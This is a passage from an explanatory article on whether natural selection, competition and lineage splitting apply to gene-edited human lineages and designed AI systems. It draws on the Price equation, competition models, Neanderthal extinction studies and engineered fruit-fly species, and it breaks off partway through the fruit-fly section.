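# Natural selection among engineered human lineages and designed AI agents

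## What selection, competition and the splitting of lineages each require

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs when its members differ, pass on their differences, and leave unequal numbers of descendants because of them. Charles Darwin developed the idea for plants and animals, and biologists have since generalized it to anything that reproduces. Two new kinds of lineage, or line of ancestors and descendants, test how widely it applies. People may one day modify their children's genes, and different groups may make different changes. Developers already build each new version of an AI system partly from the code, data or outputs of earlier ones. Some writers expect such lineages to compete and replace one another as biological populations do. Others expect deliberate design and human control to change the process or stop it.

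Arguments on both sides often confuse three claims: that selection is operating, that a population has split into separate lineages, and that one lineage is displacing another. Each has its own conditions, and none implies the next. Selection can continue for thousands of generations in a population that never divides. Two populations that no longer interbreed can share a valley indefinitely if they depend on different resources, as deer and squirrels do.

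### Lewontin's conditions and fitness

The standard statement of what selection requires comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, drew three principles from Darwin's argument: individuals vary, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable. His later versions require variation in a trait, inheritance of that trait, and differences in reproduction that go with it, so fitness itself need not be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows why the change was needed. Suppose height is heritable and tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones in one generation. Average height then rises in the next generation, even if height no longer affects reproduction by then.

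Genes are not on the list. Inheritance requires only a correlation between parent and offspring, and Lewontin allowed for cultural as well as Mendelian inheritance. Variation does not have to be random either. Godfrey-Smith holds that Darwinian evolution can proceed on variation that is biased in one direction, even a useful one, although selection may then explain less of the result. He also does not distinguish natural from artificial selection, because he thinks the distinction has no theoretical importance within biology. Design or selective breeding therefore does not by itself put a lineage outside the theory.

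Natural selection does not require scarcity. Lewontin gives the example of two bacterial strains growing in more nutrient broth than they can use. Suppose they start in equal numbers, and one divides every twenty minutes and the other every thirty. In an hour, the fast strain multiplies eightfold and the slow strain fourfold. Selection has reduced the slow strain's share of the flask from a half to a third, even though its numbers have grown.

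Fitness in this theory is the expected number of descendants or copies that a variant leaves, not its ability or worth. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, an introductory chapter by Godfrey-Smith, gives the example of an organism with an even chance of leaving ten offspring or none. Its expected number is five, whichever outcome occurs. Expected and actual numbers need to be distinguished because some variants spread by luck, which biologists call drift. Other traits spread because they happen to accompany a useful one. To exclude both cases, Godfrey-Smith adds to Lewontin's list the requirement that differences in the trait help cause some individuals to reproduce more than others.

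A variant's fitness also depends on its environment. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA molecules copy themselves in a test tube. With a chemical present that interfered with copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

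Counting offspring can mislead when lineages reproduce at different speeds. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types whose individuals each divide into two offspring, one type after a day and the other after two days. The first type grows by a factor of 2 a day and the second by about 1.41, so after ten days the first has multiplied 1,024-fold and the second 32-fold. Any comparison between organisms with generations of decades and programs that copy in seconds therefore has to use rates per unit of time.

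### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions tell us when to expect selection but not how much change it produces, or whether something else is pushing the other way. For that, biologists use an equation that George Price published in the early 1970s. In one common form it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E_w(Δz)

Here z is the value of some trait in each parent, z̄ is its average over the population, and w is relative fitness, which is a parent's number of offspring divided by the average number. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is positive when parents with high values of the trait leave more offspring than average. The transmission term, E_w(Δz), is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, with each parent weighted by its fitness.

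In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) derives the equation in two steps. The first weights the parents by their reproductive success, as if all offspring were exact copies. The second replaces each parent's trait value with the average value among its offspring. The change in the mean trait value at each step is one term of the equation.

A small example shows both at work. Two variants, A and B, begin with equal shares of a population.

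| | Variant A | Variant B | Population mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share before reproduction | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Trait value of parents | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fitness | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Share after selection | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Trait value of offspring, exact copying | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Trait value of offspring, redesign to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With exact copying, selection raises the mean trait from 0.5 to 0.6, a gain of 0.1. Suppose instead that every parent redesigns its offspring to have a trait value of 0.5. The offspring of A fall by 0.5 and make up 0.6 of the new generation, while those of B rise by 0.5 and make up 0.4. The transmission term is therefore 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.1, which cancels the gain from selection and leaves the mean unchanged. Selection still occurred, because A left 1.5 times as many offspring as B. The redesign also removes all variation in the trait, so selection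 cannot act on it in the next generation unless new differences appear.

Directed variation, in which someone or something chooses changes in descendants for their expected effect, can also reinforce selection. If every parent had set its offspring's value to 1, the transmission term would have been +0.4 and the mean would have risen by 0.5 in one generation. Selection would have contributed only a fifth of that rise.

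The same cancellation can happen under a less extreme rule. Godfrey-Smith adapts a case from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which twelve individuals differ in a trait, those with high values have more offspring, and the trait has a heritability of 0.74. Because some offspring have slightly lower values than their parents, the next generation has exactly the same composition as the last. All three of Lewontin's conditions hold in this case, so they are only approximately sufficient for change.

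Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, uses a simulation to show that a trait can decline even while selection favours it. He simulated 1,000 singers over twenty generations, with each new singer learning from five in the generation before, and tracked how unpredictable the songs were. In one run, learners preferred simple songs, and the songs became simpler. In another, they chose teachers at random but simplified what they heard, with almost the same result. In a third, they preferred singers with the most elaborate songs, so selection favoured complexity throughout, but they forgot enough of the difficult passages that the songs still became simpler. Someone who saw only the falling averages could not tell the three runs apart.

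Nettle explains why biologists rarely face this problem. DNA replication is faithful, the shuffling of genes into eggs and sperm is usually fair, and mutations are random with respect to their usefulness, so the transmission term in genetics is normally close to zero. Cultural transmission passes through minds, whose purposes and habits can bias it. Designed lineages resemble culture in this way, so a steady trend in their traits is weak evidence that selection produced it.

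The equation is an accounting identity that holds for any two generations once both have been measured. It cannot predict a third on its own, because the covariance measured in one generation may have disappeared by the next.

#### Fisher's theorem

If the trait in the Price equation is fitness itself, and offspring match their parents exactly, the transmission term vanishes and the equation reduces to:

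change in mean fitness = variance in fitness ÷ mean fitness

A variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness never falls. In the example above, the variance in fitness is 0.04, and with exact copying the mean rises from 1.00 to 1.04. This is a simple form of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher stated in 1930 and took to be exact and general. *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) notes that the theorem, read as a claim about total change, is exact only under very restricted assumptions. *The Price equation program* (2018) gives a reading closer to Fisher's intention, in which the theorem covers only the change that selection causes and that inherited genes carry into the next generation.

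Ordinary mutation can prevent evolution from making a population fitter, although the theorem is sometimes taken to guarantee that it will. Harris, whose main subject is AI systems that design their successors, shows this by modelling fitness as a hill over a space of possible genotypes, with offspring scattered at random around their parents. Families on a tall, narrow peak keep losing offspring down its sides. With two genetic dimensions and a typical mutation as large as the peak is wide, his formula gives a long-run population growth of only 38 per cent of the peak's height. For a hill ten times as wide, with mutations of the same size, the figure is 90 per cent. A population on the wide hill would therefore outgrow one on a narrow peak twice as high, because what a variant's offspring are like can matter more than how many it has. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and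 Harris cites experiments on evolving viruses that support it.

### When one population displaces another

The bacteria in surplus broth could both keep growing. In a finite flask they eventually cannot, and a gain for one then begins to mean a loss for the other. *Evolution and Natural Selection* describes the same pattern in the rabbits that colonists brought to Australia. While the population was exploding, the fittest rabbits multiplied, but so did many less fit ones. Later, one type could increase only if another decreased. A theory of displacement has to start with scarcity, because scarcity ties relative success to absolute success.

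The simplest such theory is the model that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed independently in the 1920s. For two populations with numbers N₁ and N₂ it reads:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × [1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂)/K₁]

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × [1 − (N₂ + a₂₁N₁)/K₂]

Each r is the rate at which a population grows when there is plenty of room. Each K is a carrying capacity, the number at which a population living alone stops growing. The competition coefficient a₁₂ converts members of population 2 into their equivalent in members of population 1. If a₁₂ is 0.5, two members of population 2 use up as much of population 1's carrying capacity as one member of population 1.

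Whether the two can coexist depends on whether each can recover when it is rare. Let population 2 be alone at its carrying capacity K₂, and introduce a handful of population 1. The newcomers increase only if a₁₂K₂ is less than K₁. The same reasoning applies with the roles exchanged, so stable coexistence requires both

a₁₂ < K₁/K₂ and a₂₁ < K₂/K₁

Two populations with carrying capacities of 1,000 and 800 can coexist stably only if the competition coefficient for population 2's effect on population 1 is below 1.25 and the coefficient for the reverse effect is below 0.8. If both coefficients are 0.5, the populations settle at 800 and 400, so both persist but each is smaller than it would be alone. If both are 1, only population 1 can grow from rarity, and it drives population 2 to extinction. If both coefficients exceed their limits, neither population can invade the other, and whichever is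 established first usually persists.

The growth rates r do not appear in the inequalities. A population that breeds faster fills empty space sooner, and where neither population can invade the other, that head start may decide which one survives. Otherwise, survival depends on a population's ability to keep growing in a full environment on what the other leaves, regardless of how fast it breeds.

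Competitive exclusion is the loss of one population because another uses the same limiting resource more effectively. The model shows why shared needs lead to it. Suppose both populations depend only on the same food, and a member of population 2 eats c times as much as a member of population 1. Then a₁₂ equals c and a₂₁ equals 1/c. Coexistence would require c to be both less than and greater than K₁/K₂, which is impossible. If the populations eat partly different foods, some of what each individual eats is food the other population doesn't use. Both coefficients are then lower, so both conditions for coexistence can hold. When they do, each population limits its own growth more than it limits the other's.

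The model assumes a constant environment, thorough mixing and fixed coefficients. Real populations often avoid the exclusion it predicts because of refuges, changing seasons or diseases that hit the more common type harder. The model also assumes that animals breed whenever they have the means. A farmer can keep two breeds of cattle indefinitely on hay that would support only the hardier breed in the wild, by fixing the size of each herd. The hay is just as scarce, but the farmer's decision replaces the model's growth terms in determining how many of each breed there are.

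### How populations split

In a sexual species, interbreeding keeps moving genes between families. *Evolution and Natural Selection* uses a diagram from the biologist Willi Hennig that shows sexual reproduction linking individual organisms into a network, and the origin of a new species as a break in that network. Gene flow is the movement of genes between populations. Two populations are reproductively isolated when they cannot or do not produce fertile offspring together.

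Geographic separation is the simplest way for a lineage to begin splitting. A mountain range or a stretch of sea stops gene flow, and mutation, drift and selection then change the populations on each side independently. Separation alone does not make two species, because the populations interbreed and merge again if the barrier disappears early enough.

When individuals prefer partners like themselves, mate choice can reduce gene flow without any barrier. But it is a fragile basis for a split, because sex keeps reshuffling genes. An allele (a version of a gene) that makes its bearers prefer large mates will soon appear in small individuals too, unless mixed offspring do badly or a single gene affects both size and preference. The preference also has to be nearly universal to stop gene flow, since even a few exceptions in each generation carry genes across.

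The most durable form of isolation is genetic. In the 1930s and 1940s, Theodosius Dobzhansky and Hermann Muller explained how two populations could come to produce sterile or inviable hybrids without either population passing through a harmful stage. Suppose the ancestor has the genotype aabb. In one population a new allele, A, spreads and produces AAbb. In the other, a new allele of a different gene, B, spreads and produces aaBB. Each allele works well on the background in which it arose. But A and B have never occurred in the same body, so selection has had no opportunity to remove a bad combination of the two, and an AaBb hybrid is the first to carry it. The number of possible incompatibilities grows roughly with the square of the number of genetic differences. Ten differences make 45 pairs that might be incompatible, and a hundred make 4,950.

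#### How much migration keeps populations alike

Short of complete isolation, biologists measure how far populations have diverged with a quantity called F_ST, which runs from 0, when all populations have the same allele frequencies, to 1, when they share none of their variation. In Sewall Wright's island model it settles at about

F_ST ≈ 1/(4Nm + 1)

where N is the effective number of breeding individuals in each population and m is the fraction of them that are immigrants in each generation.

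The formula expresses a balance between drift and immigration. In a population of N individuals with two copies of each gene, drift makes gene copies more alike at a rate of 1/(2N) per generation. Immigration reduces this similarity at a rate of about 2m, since either of any two copies may come from an immigrant. F_ST is drift's rate divided by the sum of the two rates, (1/(2N)) ÷ (1/(2N) + 2m), which simplifies to the expression above. Population size and migration rate affect F_ST only through their product Nm, the number of migrants per generation. One migrant per generation gives an F_ST of 0.2 in a population of a hundred or a million. Ten migrants per generation give 0.02, and one migrant every ten generations gives 0.71.

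The model assumes populations of equal and constant size, the same migration rate everywhere, enough time to reach equilibrium, no selection and negligible mutation. *Estimating gene flow in island populations* adds that, in its version, allele frequencies among immigrants stay constant. In *Indirect measures of gene flow and migration*, Whitlock and McCauley (1999) object to the common practice of inverting the formula to estimate migration from genetic data, because real populations rarely meet these conditions. Pedersen notes in a summary of their paper that selection can raise or lower F_ST. Estimation is also difficult in practice when F_ST is below about 0.2, because the curve is so flat there that small differences in F_ST are a poor guide to migration, as Memorial University's *FST as a function of Nm in an island model* illustrates.

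Engineered lineages are most obviously likely to violate the assumption of no selection and negligible mutation. If parents in one population all edit the same gene in each generation, that gene can stay distinct despite enough migration to keep the rest of the genome nearly uniform across populations. The formula is therefore a guide only to the unedited part of the genome.

The interbreeding test for whether lineages have split does not apply directly to things that copy themselves without sex. Every changed copy starts a new branch, and no interbreeding holds the branches together. Borrowing can still connect them. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich describe how horizontal transmission, the passing of traits between contemporaries rather than from parent to offspring, tangles the branches of a family tree. It is common among bacteria and pervasive in technology, where companies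 take ideas from their competitors. How separate the branches become depends on how much they copy from one another.

### More and less Darwinian populations

A population can satisfy Lewontin's conditions and still evolve very differently from a species of beetle. Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) accounts for this by treating Darwinian populations as a matter of degree. He defines a Darwinian population as any collection of things with the capacity to evolve by natural selection. Some are paradigm cases, able to build up complex adaptations over time, and others are marginal. He locates each population in a space with at least eight dimensions, which Burian's 2010 review of the book and Abrantes's *Culture and Transitions in Individuality* both set out.

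| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| H | Fidelity of inheritance |
| C | Continuity: whether small changes in a trait make only small changes in fitness |
| S | How far reproductive success depends on an individual's intrinsic features and not on its circumstances |
| V | Abundance of variation |
| α | Reproductive competition: how far one individual's success affects another's |
| B | Bottleneck: how far each new individual starts from a narrow beginning, such as a single cell |
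| G | Reproductive specialisation of parts, such as the division between egg or sperm cells and the rest of the body |
| I | Integration of the whole, including division of labour among its parts |

Burian explains that when H is high but C and S are low, circumstances determine who survives and the population drifts. Where fitness depends on C, we can picture fitness as height on a landscape. If the landscape is rugged, a population gets stuck on a minor peak because every path to a higher one leads through a valley of lower fitness.

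A population can also move through this space. Abrantes describes what Godfrey-Smith calls de-Darwinization, in which the parts of a larger whole lose their Darwinian character. An animal's cells descend from free-living ancestors that competed with one another, but they now start from one fertilised egg, so they hardly vary, and most leave no descendants beyond the body. Selection among them can still occur, though. Lewontin points out that in a tumour, certain cells escape the normal controls on division and crowd out their neighbours.

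Writers disagree about the dimension α. Lewontin did not consider competition for a scarce resource part of the core argument, but Matthewson (2015), in *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations*, treats reproductive competition as a core attribute of any population capable of paradigmatic selection. *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis* holds that individuals form one Darwinian population only if they affect one another's fitness. The disagreement is partly about words, since nobody denies that the faster strain in the broth increases its share. But it matters for lineages that live far apart, because if two groups have no effect on each other, one may outgrow the other a thousandfold without having competed with it.

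Boudry and Friederich apply the framework to AI and argue, through a comparison with domestication, that evolution becomes less paradigmatically Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. Designers can foresee some of the effects of a change, so they can make large leaps where a biological population would have to move in small steps. This is compatible with Godfrey-Smith's earlier point that directed variation does not rule out selection, because selection still sorts the designs even though it contributed less to producing them.

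Something successful can also spread without reproducing. *Evolution and Natural Selection* contrasts organisms, which make more of themselves, with habits learned by trial and error, which a person repeats because the brain registers a reward. In the same way, a central authority might keep and multiply whichever lineages it preferred, and a change in its preferences would change which lineages grew.

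### Four questions for any pair of lineages

The same four questions apply to Neanderthals and modern humans, genetically edited families, settlements in space, uploads (hypothetical minds run on computers by emulating particular human brains) and AI models.

1. Does selection operate? That requires heritable differences that affect reproduction, and a check on whether changes between parent and offspring outweigh them.
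2. Do the lineages separate? For sexual organisms the answer turns on gene flow and reproductive isolation, and for copied things on how much they borrow from each other.
3. Do they need the same limited resource? Without that overlap, one lineage can grow without competitively excluding the other.
4. Who controls reproduction: the members of the lineages themselves, or someone else who decides how many of each there will be?

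## Neanderthals and modern humans as competing lineages

Neanderthals and modern humans are the best-studied case of two human lineages that lived apart for a long time and then met again. The Neanderthals had disappeared by about ten thousand years after the main period of contact began. This makes the case an obvious precedent for the prediction that modified humans will replace unmodified ones. How well the precedent applies depends on why the Neanderthals disappeared, and researchers have reproduced the disappearance in models based on quite different causes.

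### Separation, contact and disappearance

The two lineages separated more than half a million years ago. *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* gives a range of 520,000 to 630,000 years, and *A modern human range expansion ~300,000 years ago explains Neandertal origins* gives 694,000 to 825,000. Neanderthals spread across Eurasia from Iberia to the Altai Mountains, while modern humans evolved in Africa. Neanderthals still interbred with relatives of modern humans some 200,000 to 300,000 years ago, which gave them about 5 per cent of their ancestry.

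The interbreeding that left Neanderthal DNA in people today came much later. Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024), in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, dated it using the remains of people who lived about 45,000 years ago at Ranis in Germany and Zlatý kůň in Czechia. Neanderthal DNA enters a family in long stretches, which the shuffling of genes breaks into shorter ones over the generations. The team calculated from the length of the stretches that these people lived 56 to 98 generations after the interbreeding, or roughly 1,600 to 2,800 years at 29 years per generation. Adding this to the radiocarbon date of one Ranis individual places the interbreeding 45,000 to 49,000 years ago. Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues (2024), in *Neanderthal ancestry through time*, used more than 300 ancient and modern genomes to date the interbreeding to a single extended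 period between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago.

Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after sharing Europe with modern humans for at least 5,000 years. Sümer and colleagues put the Neanderthal share of present-day non-African ancestry at 2 to 3 per cent. Other estimates put the average nearer 2 per cent, with individuals ranging from 1 to 4 per cent.

### Competition for food

The climate physicist Axel Timmermann tested competitive exclusion in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020). He simulated Neanderthals and modern humans moving across ice-age Eurasia as temperature, rainfall and vegetation changed. In the simulation, the two groups ate the same food and a small fraction interbred. According to his institute, the IBS Center for Climate Physics, he could switch competition, interbreeding and abrupt climate change on and off and compare each result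 with the fossil, genetic and archaeological record.

Abrupt climate change contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction in some regions, especially northern Europe, but did not drive it as a whole. Neanderthals had already survived sharper climate swings. In simulation, the extinction was realistic only when modern humans were considerably better than Neanderthals at exploiting scarce food.

Timmermann set that advantage as an input to the model and tried different values. The model does not specify its source, but the institute suggests better hunting, resistance to disease or higher fertility. The simulation therefore shows that a large advantage could have been enough to cause the extinction. It would show that such an advantage was necessary only if the model omitted nothing else that could have had the same effect. The institute's announcement rules out interbreeding as a cause of the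 extinction, whereas Timmermann's conference abstract, *Simulating Neanderthal extinction* (2020), lists low levels of interbreeding alongside competition as a primary driver.

### Migration and chance

Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, assumed that neither species had an advantage and that the two did not interbreed. In their model, Africa and Europe (including the Levant) each have room for a fixed number of hunter-gatherer bands. At each step, one randomly chosen band dies out, and a copy of another random band from the same region replaces it, regardless of species. Occasionally, a band from Africa is also among the candidates to fill a vacancy in Europe.

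If migration runs only out of Africa, modern humans always replace Neanderthals in the end. The number of modern human bands in Europe drifts up and down, but if they die out there, later migrants can re-establish them. Neanderthals have no outside population to replenish them, so their extinction is permanent. The number of steps until replacement grows roughly with the square of the number of bands Europe can hold, so doubling that capacity roughly quadruples the steps.

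When bands migrate in both directions, the outcome is uncertain, but the species with the larger population is more likely to win. If bands in both regions are equally likely to migrate, the odds in its favour are nearly the square of the ratio of population sizes, so a tenfold difference gives odds of nearly a hundred to one. In simulations with that difference, Neanderthals had an even chance only when their migration rate was about a hundred times that of modern humans.

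The timing of the replacement does not by itself rule out chance, although chance works slowly and a very fast replacement would count against this model. Kolodny and Feldman assumed an overlap of 12,000 years and tested whether this fell among the fastest 5 per cent of simulated replacements. For a European population of 5,000 in bands of 50, it did so only if each territory changed hands less than about once in 500 years, or fewer than about 24 times in all. If the overlap lasted only 5,000 years, 24 changes would require a new occupant about every 200 years, a replacement rate of about 12 per cent per 25-year generation. They cite rates of 2 to 30 per cent in recent traditional societies, although those were settled farming groups far larger than a foraging band.

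Bands of both species still compete in the model, because they fill a limited number of places. Kolodny and Feldman also accept that the species probably differed in ways that affected fitness, but they argue that chance can outweigh a small advantage in a small population. If only a few hundred individuals were in contact, even an advantage of 1 per cent might have made little difference.

### Small and scattered populations

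In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) simulated Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 over 10,000 years, with no modern humans present. They ran each setting ten times. They took birth and death rates from data on modern humans, mainly hunter-gatherers, so the simulated Neanderthals had no built-in inferiority. On its own, inbreeding endangered only the populations of 50.

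Allee effects were more dangerous. These are falls in reproduction that occur when a population is too sparse for its members to find mates or helpers easily. The team used the formula

E = p₀ × N/(N + A)

where E is the share of women who give birth in a year, p₀ is that share when numbers are no constraint, N is the population size and A is the strength of the effect. They set p₀ at about a third, which means a birth every three years. In a population of 1,000 with A at 301, the share falls to a quarter and the interval rises to four years. All ten runs then ended in extinction. Average intervals among recent hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so four years is not unusual.

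However, nobody has measured A for humans, and it must be very high for a large population to go extinct. At 70,000, the top of the published range for Neanderthal numbers, extinction required an interval of 3.84 years. The formula then implies an A of nearly 20,000, which means that even a population of 20,000 would breed at only half the normal rate. That seems implausible for a well-connected population, but less so if Neanderthals lived in small, isolated groups, as the genetic evidence suggests. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* adds skeletal evidence of inbreeding.

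Degioanni and colleagues (2019), in *Living on the edge*, calculated that a fall of only 0.4 per cent in the survival of the youngest children would have led to Neanderthal extinction in 10,000 years, and a fall of just under 1.5 per cent in less than 2,000. A new disease that cut infant survival by 10 per cent would have wiped Neanderthals out much faster than the archaeological record suggests they disappeared.

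These models do not explain the timing well. Neanderthals had been few for some 400,000 years, yet they vanished soon after modern humans spread into Europe. Vaesen and colleagues reply that a small population can survive for a long time before chance events wipe it out. They add that modern humans may have settled between Neanderthal groups and cut them off from one another. In that case, modern humans would have hastened the extinction without competing for the same food.

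### Absorption by interbreeding

A population can also disappear because its descendants gradually become members of another. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, assume Neanderthal groups of constant size, a much larger population of modern humans, and no difference in fitness. In each cycle of immigration, modern humans replace a fraction χ of a group and then interbreed with the rest. After j cycles, the Neanderthal share of the group's genes is

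q = (1 − χ)ʲ

If newcomers arrive once a century and make up 5 per cent of the group each time, the Neanderthal share falls to 0.5 per cent after 103 cycles, or a little over 10,000 years. In this model, newcomer fractions between 0.8 and 8 per cent per cycle give nearly complete substitution in 10,000 to 30,000 years, depending on the interval between cycles.

The four models make different assumptions about competition, superiority and interbreeding:

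| Model | Shared resource | Advantage to modern humans | Interbreeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timmermann | Food | Large | A little |
| Kolodny and Feldman | Places for bands | None | None |
| Vaesen and colleagues | None: modern humans are absent | None | None |
| Amadei and colleagues | Places within groups of constant size | None | Free |

### Evidence that separates the explanations

The absorption hypothesis makes the clearest prediction, which is that the last Neanderthals should have had a great deal of modern human ancestry. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* reports on ten Neanderthals who lived between about 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. If their ancestors had mixed with the incoming modern humans, their genomes should contain several modern human stretches longer than one centimorgan, a unit of genetic length. The longest candidate stretch was 0.41 centimorgans.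 One of the ten came from a layer that also held a bone attributed to modern humans, so distance alone may not explain the absence of mixing.

Amadei and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with a Neanderthal from Vindija in Croatia, who had only about 2 per cent modern human ancestry. They suggest that such individuals came from rare isolated communities. That explanation fits poorly with ten cases out of ten, though all ten came from one region. The Neanderthal DNA in people today also doesn't require absorption on this scale. *Extremely Rare Interbreeding Events Can Explain Neanderthal DNA in Living Humans* (Neves and Serva, 2012) found that, if the two groups were equally fit, an exchange of one pair of individuals every 77 generations was the most likely way to produce it.

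It is harder to tell whether modern humans replaced Neanderthals through superiority or chance. In *Neandertal Demise* (2014), Villa and Roebroeks argue that the archaeological record does not show that Neanderthals were inferior enough in technology or cognition to explain their extinction. Kolodny and Feldman add that the two species' tools in the Levant were indistinguishable just before the replacement. But stone tools would show little trace of an advantage in raising children or resisting disease.

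Some genetic evidence supports the other side. Vaesen and colleagues cite an estimate by Kelley Harris and Rasmus Nielsen that inbreeding had left Neanderthals with at least 40 per cent lower fitness than modern humans. If Neanderthals actually reproduced that much less, the gap would be far too large for chance to outweigh. But the figure is inferred from genetics rather than from a count of surviving children, and Neanderthals had persisted for hundreds of thousands of years.

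Kolodny and Feldman propose a test based on how the replacement unfolded. If modern humans had a strong advantage, their numbers should rise steadily once they pass a low threshold. Under chance alone, they would sometimes become common and then decline. The people of Ranis and Zlatý kůň belonged to a modern human population that left no known descendants, which shows that modern humans could die out too. But this population numbered only a few hundred, so it may never have been common enough to be an example of such a decline. Long stretches of identical DNA from both parents, a sign of inbreeding, made up 5.2 and 7.2 per cent of its two best-preserved genomes, compared with 7.0 per cent in the Vindija Neanderthal.

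The philosophers Currie and Meneganzin object to treating small population size as an alternative explanation to competition or environment. Their objection is a strong one, because a group that loses access to food shrinks, and a smaller group is more vulnerable to bad luck. The evidence weighs against absorption into modern human populations as the main cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance, at least in northwestern Europe. It doesn't establish how much of the rest was due to modern humans' superiority, and *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal* (2025) still describes the cause as unresolved.

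### Losing a population and losing its genes

Some Neanderthal genes outlasted the Neanderthals through introgression, or gene flow between distinct lineages, but selection quickly removed many others. Present-day human genomes contain five large regions, called deserts, with almost no Neanderthal DNA. Sümer and colleagues found that most of these deserts already existed in people who lived only about 80 generations after the interbreeding.

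Much of this selection probably occurred because Neanderthal populations were small. Chance outweighs weak selection in a small population, so slightly harmful mutations can become common. Interbreeding carried these mutations into the larger modern human population, where selection could act against them more effectively. Some Neanderthal genes may also have worked badly with modern human ones, as in the hybrids that Dobzhansky and Muller described.

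Other variants spread because they were useful, and Villa and Roebroeks mention the immune system as a possible beneficiary. *Neandertal ancestry through time* (2024), the preprint of Iasi and colleagues' study, reports that most selection on Neanderthal variants, both for and against, happened immediately after the gene flow. The overall Neanderthal share then stayed fairly stable for 40,000 years, which suggests that most of the remaining Neanderthal DNA has little effect on fitness.

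A gene can therefore become far more numerous after the population it came from has disappeared. *Muscle AMP deaminase activity was lower in Neandertals than in modern humans* describes a Neanderthal variant of a muscle-enzyme gene, found at a frequency of 2 to 8 per cent in European populations. At 2 per cent, Europe's roughly 740 million people would carry about 30 million copies. Even 70,000 Neanderthals with two copies each would have carried only 140,000. The increase does not show that the variant is useful, since a neutral variant also multiplies when the population carrying it grows.

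Earlier in their history, Neanderthals survived as a population but lost their original Y chromosomes and mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mothers to children. Versions from the lineage leading to modern humans replaced both, while the rest of the genome remained overwhelmingly Neanderthal. Counting surviving genes and counting surviving populations can therefore give opposite answers about which lineage succeeded.

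### The case as a basis for forecasts

Modern humans replaced Neanderthals even though the two could still have fertile children together. One lineage can therefore replace another before they become separate species. The replacing lineage may not need to be superior either, if modern humans prevailed because they were more numerous and kept arriving.

An earlier encounter between Neanderthals and modern humans ended differently. Modern humans were in the Levant more than 100,000 years ago, but the lineages involved in those early expansions appear to have died out while Neanderthals survived. An observer at that time might have predicted that Neanderthals would outlast modern humans. The later replacement of Neanderthals is one outcome from a small number of related encounters, too few to estimate the probability that another would end the same way.

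The populations were also foragers without states, laws or medicine. When a band died out, its neighbours could take the land, and no institution reserved a place for the losing population or limited the winner's growth. The genetic differences between the populations had built up through mutation, drift and selection over more than 16,000 generations, and nobody chose which ones to pass on. A Neanderthal variant could reach modern humans only through a child of mixed ancestry, who inherited harmful genes along with useful ones. People who can edit genes could copy only the useful variant, so a lineage could adopt a rival's advantage without interbreeding.

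## Fruit flies engineered into separate species

Neanderthals and modern humans lived apart for half a million years but could still have fertile children together. Geneticists have engineered fruit flies that cannot produce living offspring with ordinary ones. When they put the two kinds in a bottle together, one often replaced the other. The outcome depended partly on the flies' fitness and partly on the starting number of each kind.

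All the experiments used *Drosophila melanogaster*, the standard laboratory fruit fly. Geneticists call the unmodified form the wild type.

### Why hybrids die and purebred flies live

Moreno (2012) made the strain in *Design and Construction of “Synthetic Species”* from mutations and inserted genes that other laboratories already had. He disabled *glass*, which flies need to make the light-sensing cells of their eyes, and added a lethal gene that turns on only when *glass* works. The flies are blind but survive and breed with one another. A hybrid inherits the lethal gene from its engineered parent and a working copy of *glass* from its wild-type parent, and dies as a pupa. This is the kind of incompatibility that Dobzhansky and Muller described, although here all the changes are in one of the two populations.

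Moreno's method is hard to repeat with other genes because few are as dispensable as *glass*. *Engineering multiple species-like genetic incompatibilities in insects* (Maselko, Feltman and colleagues, 2020) uses a more general two-part design. One part is a protein that attaches to the DNA next to an important developmental gene and makes the gene far too active. The other is a small, harmless change to that DNA that stops the protein from attaching. A single copy of the protein's gene kills a fly unless both copies of the target DNA carry the change.

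| Cross | Lethal protein | Unprotected copies of the target | Offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered × engineered | Present | 0 | Live |
| Wild type × wild type | Absent | 2 | Live |
| Engineered × wild type | Present | 1 | Die |

Geneticists can use the same method with other developmental genes. Two strains with different target genes are incompatible with each other as well as with the wild type, because each lacks protection against the other's protein.

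### Hybrid survival and the cost of the barrier

In Moreno's crosses at 17°C, all 343 hybrids died, whether the mother or the father was engineered. He then kept the engineered strain together with white-eyed wild-type flies for 13 generations and found no adult hybrids. The culture contained more than a thousand dead pupae, which suggests the two kinds often mated. Moreno reports totals rather than each strain's share over time, so his results do not show whether one was increasing relative to the other.

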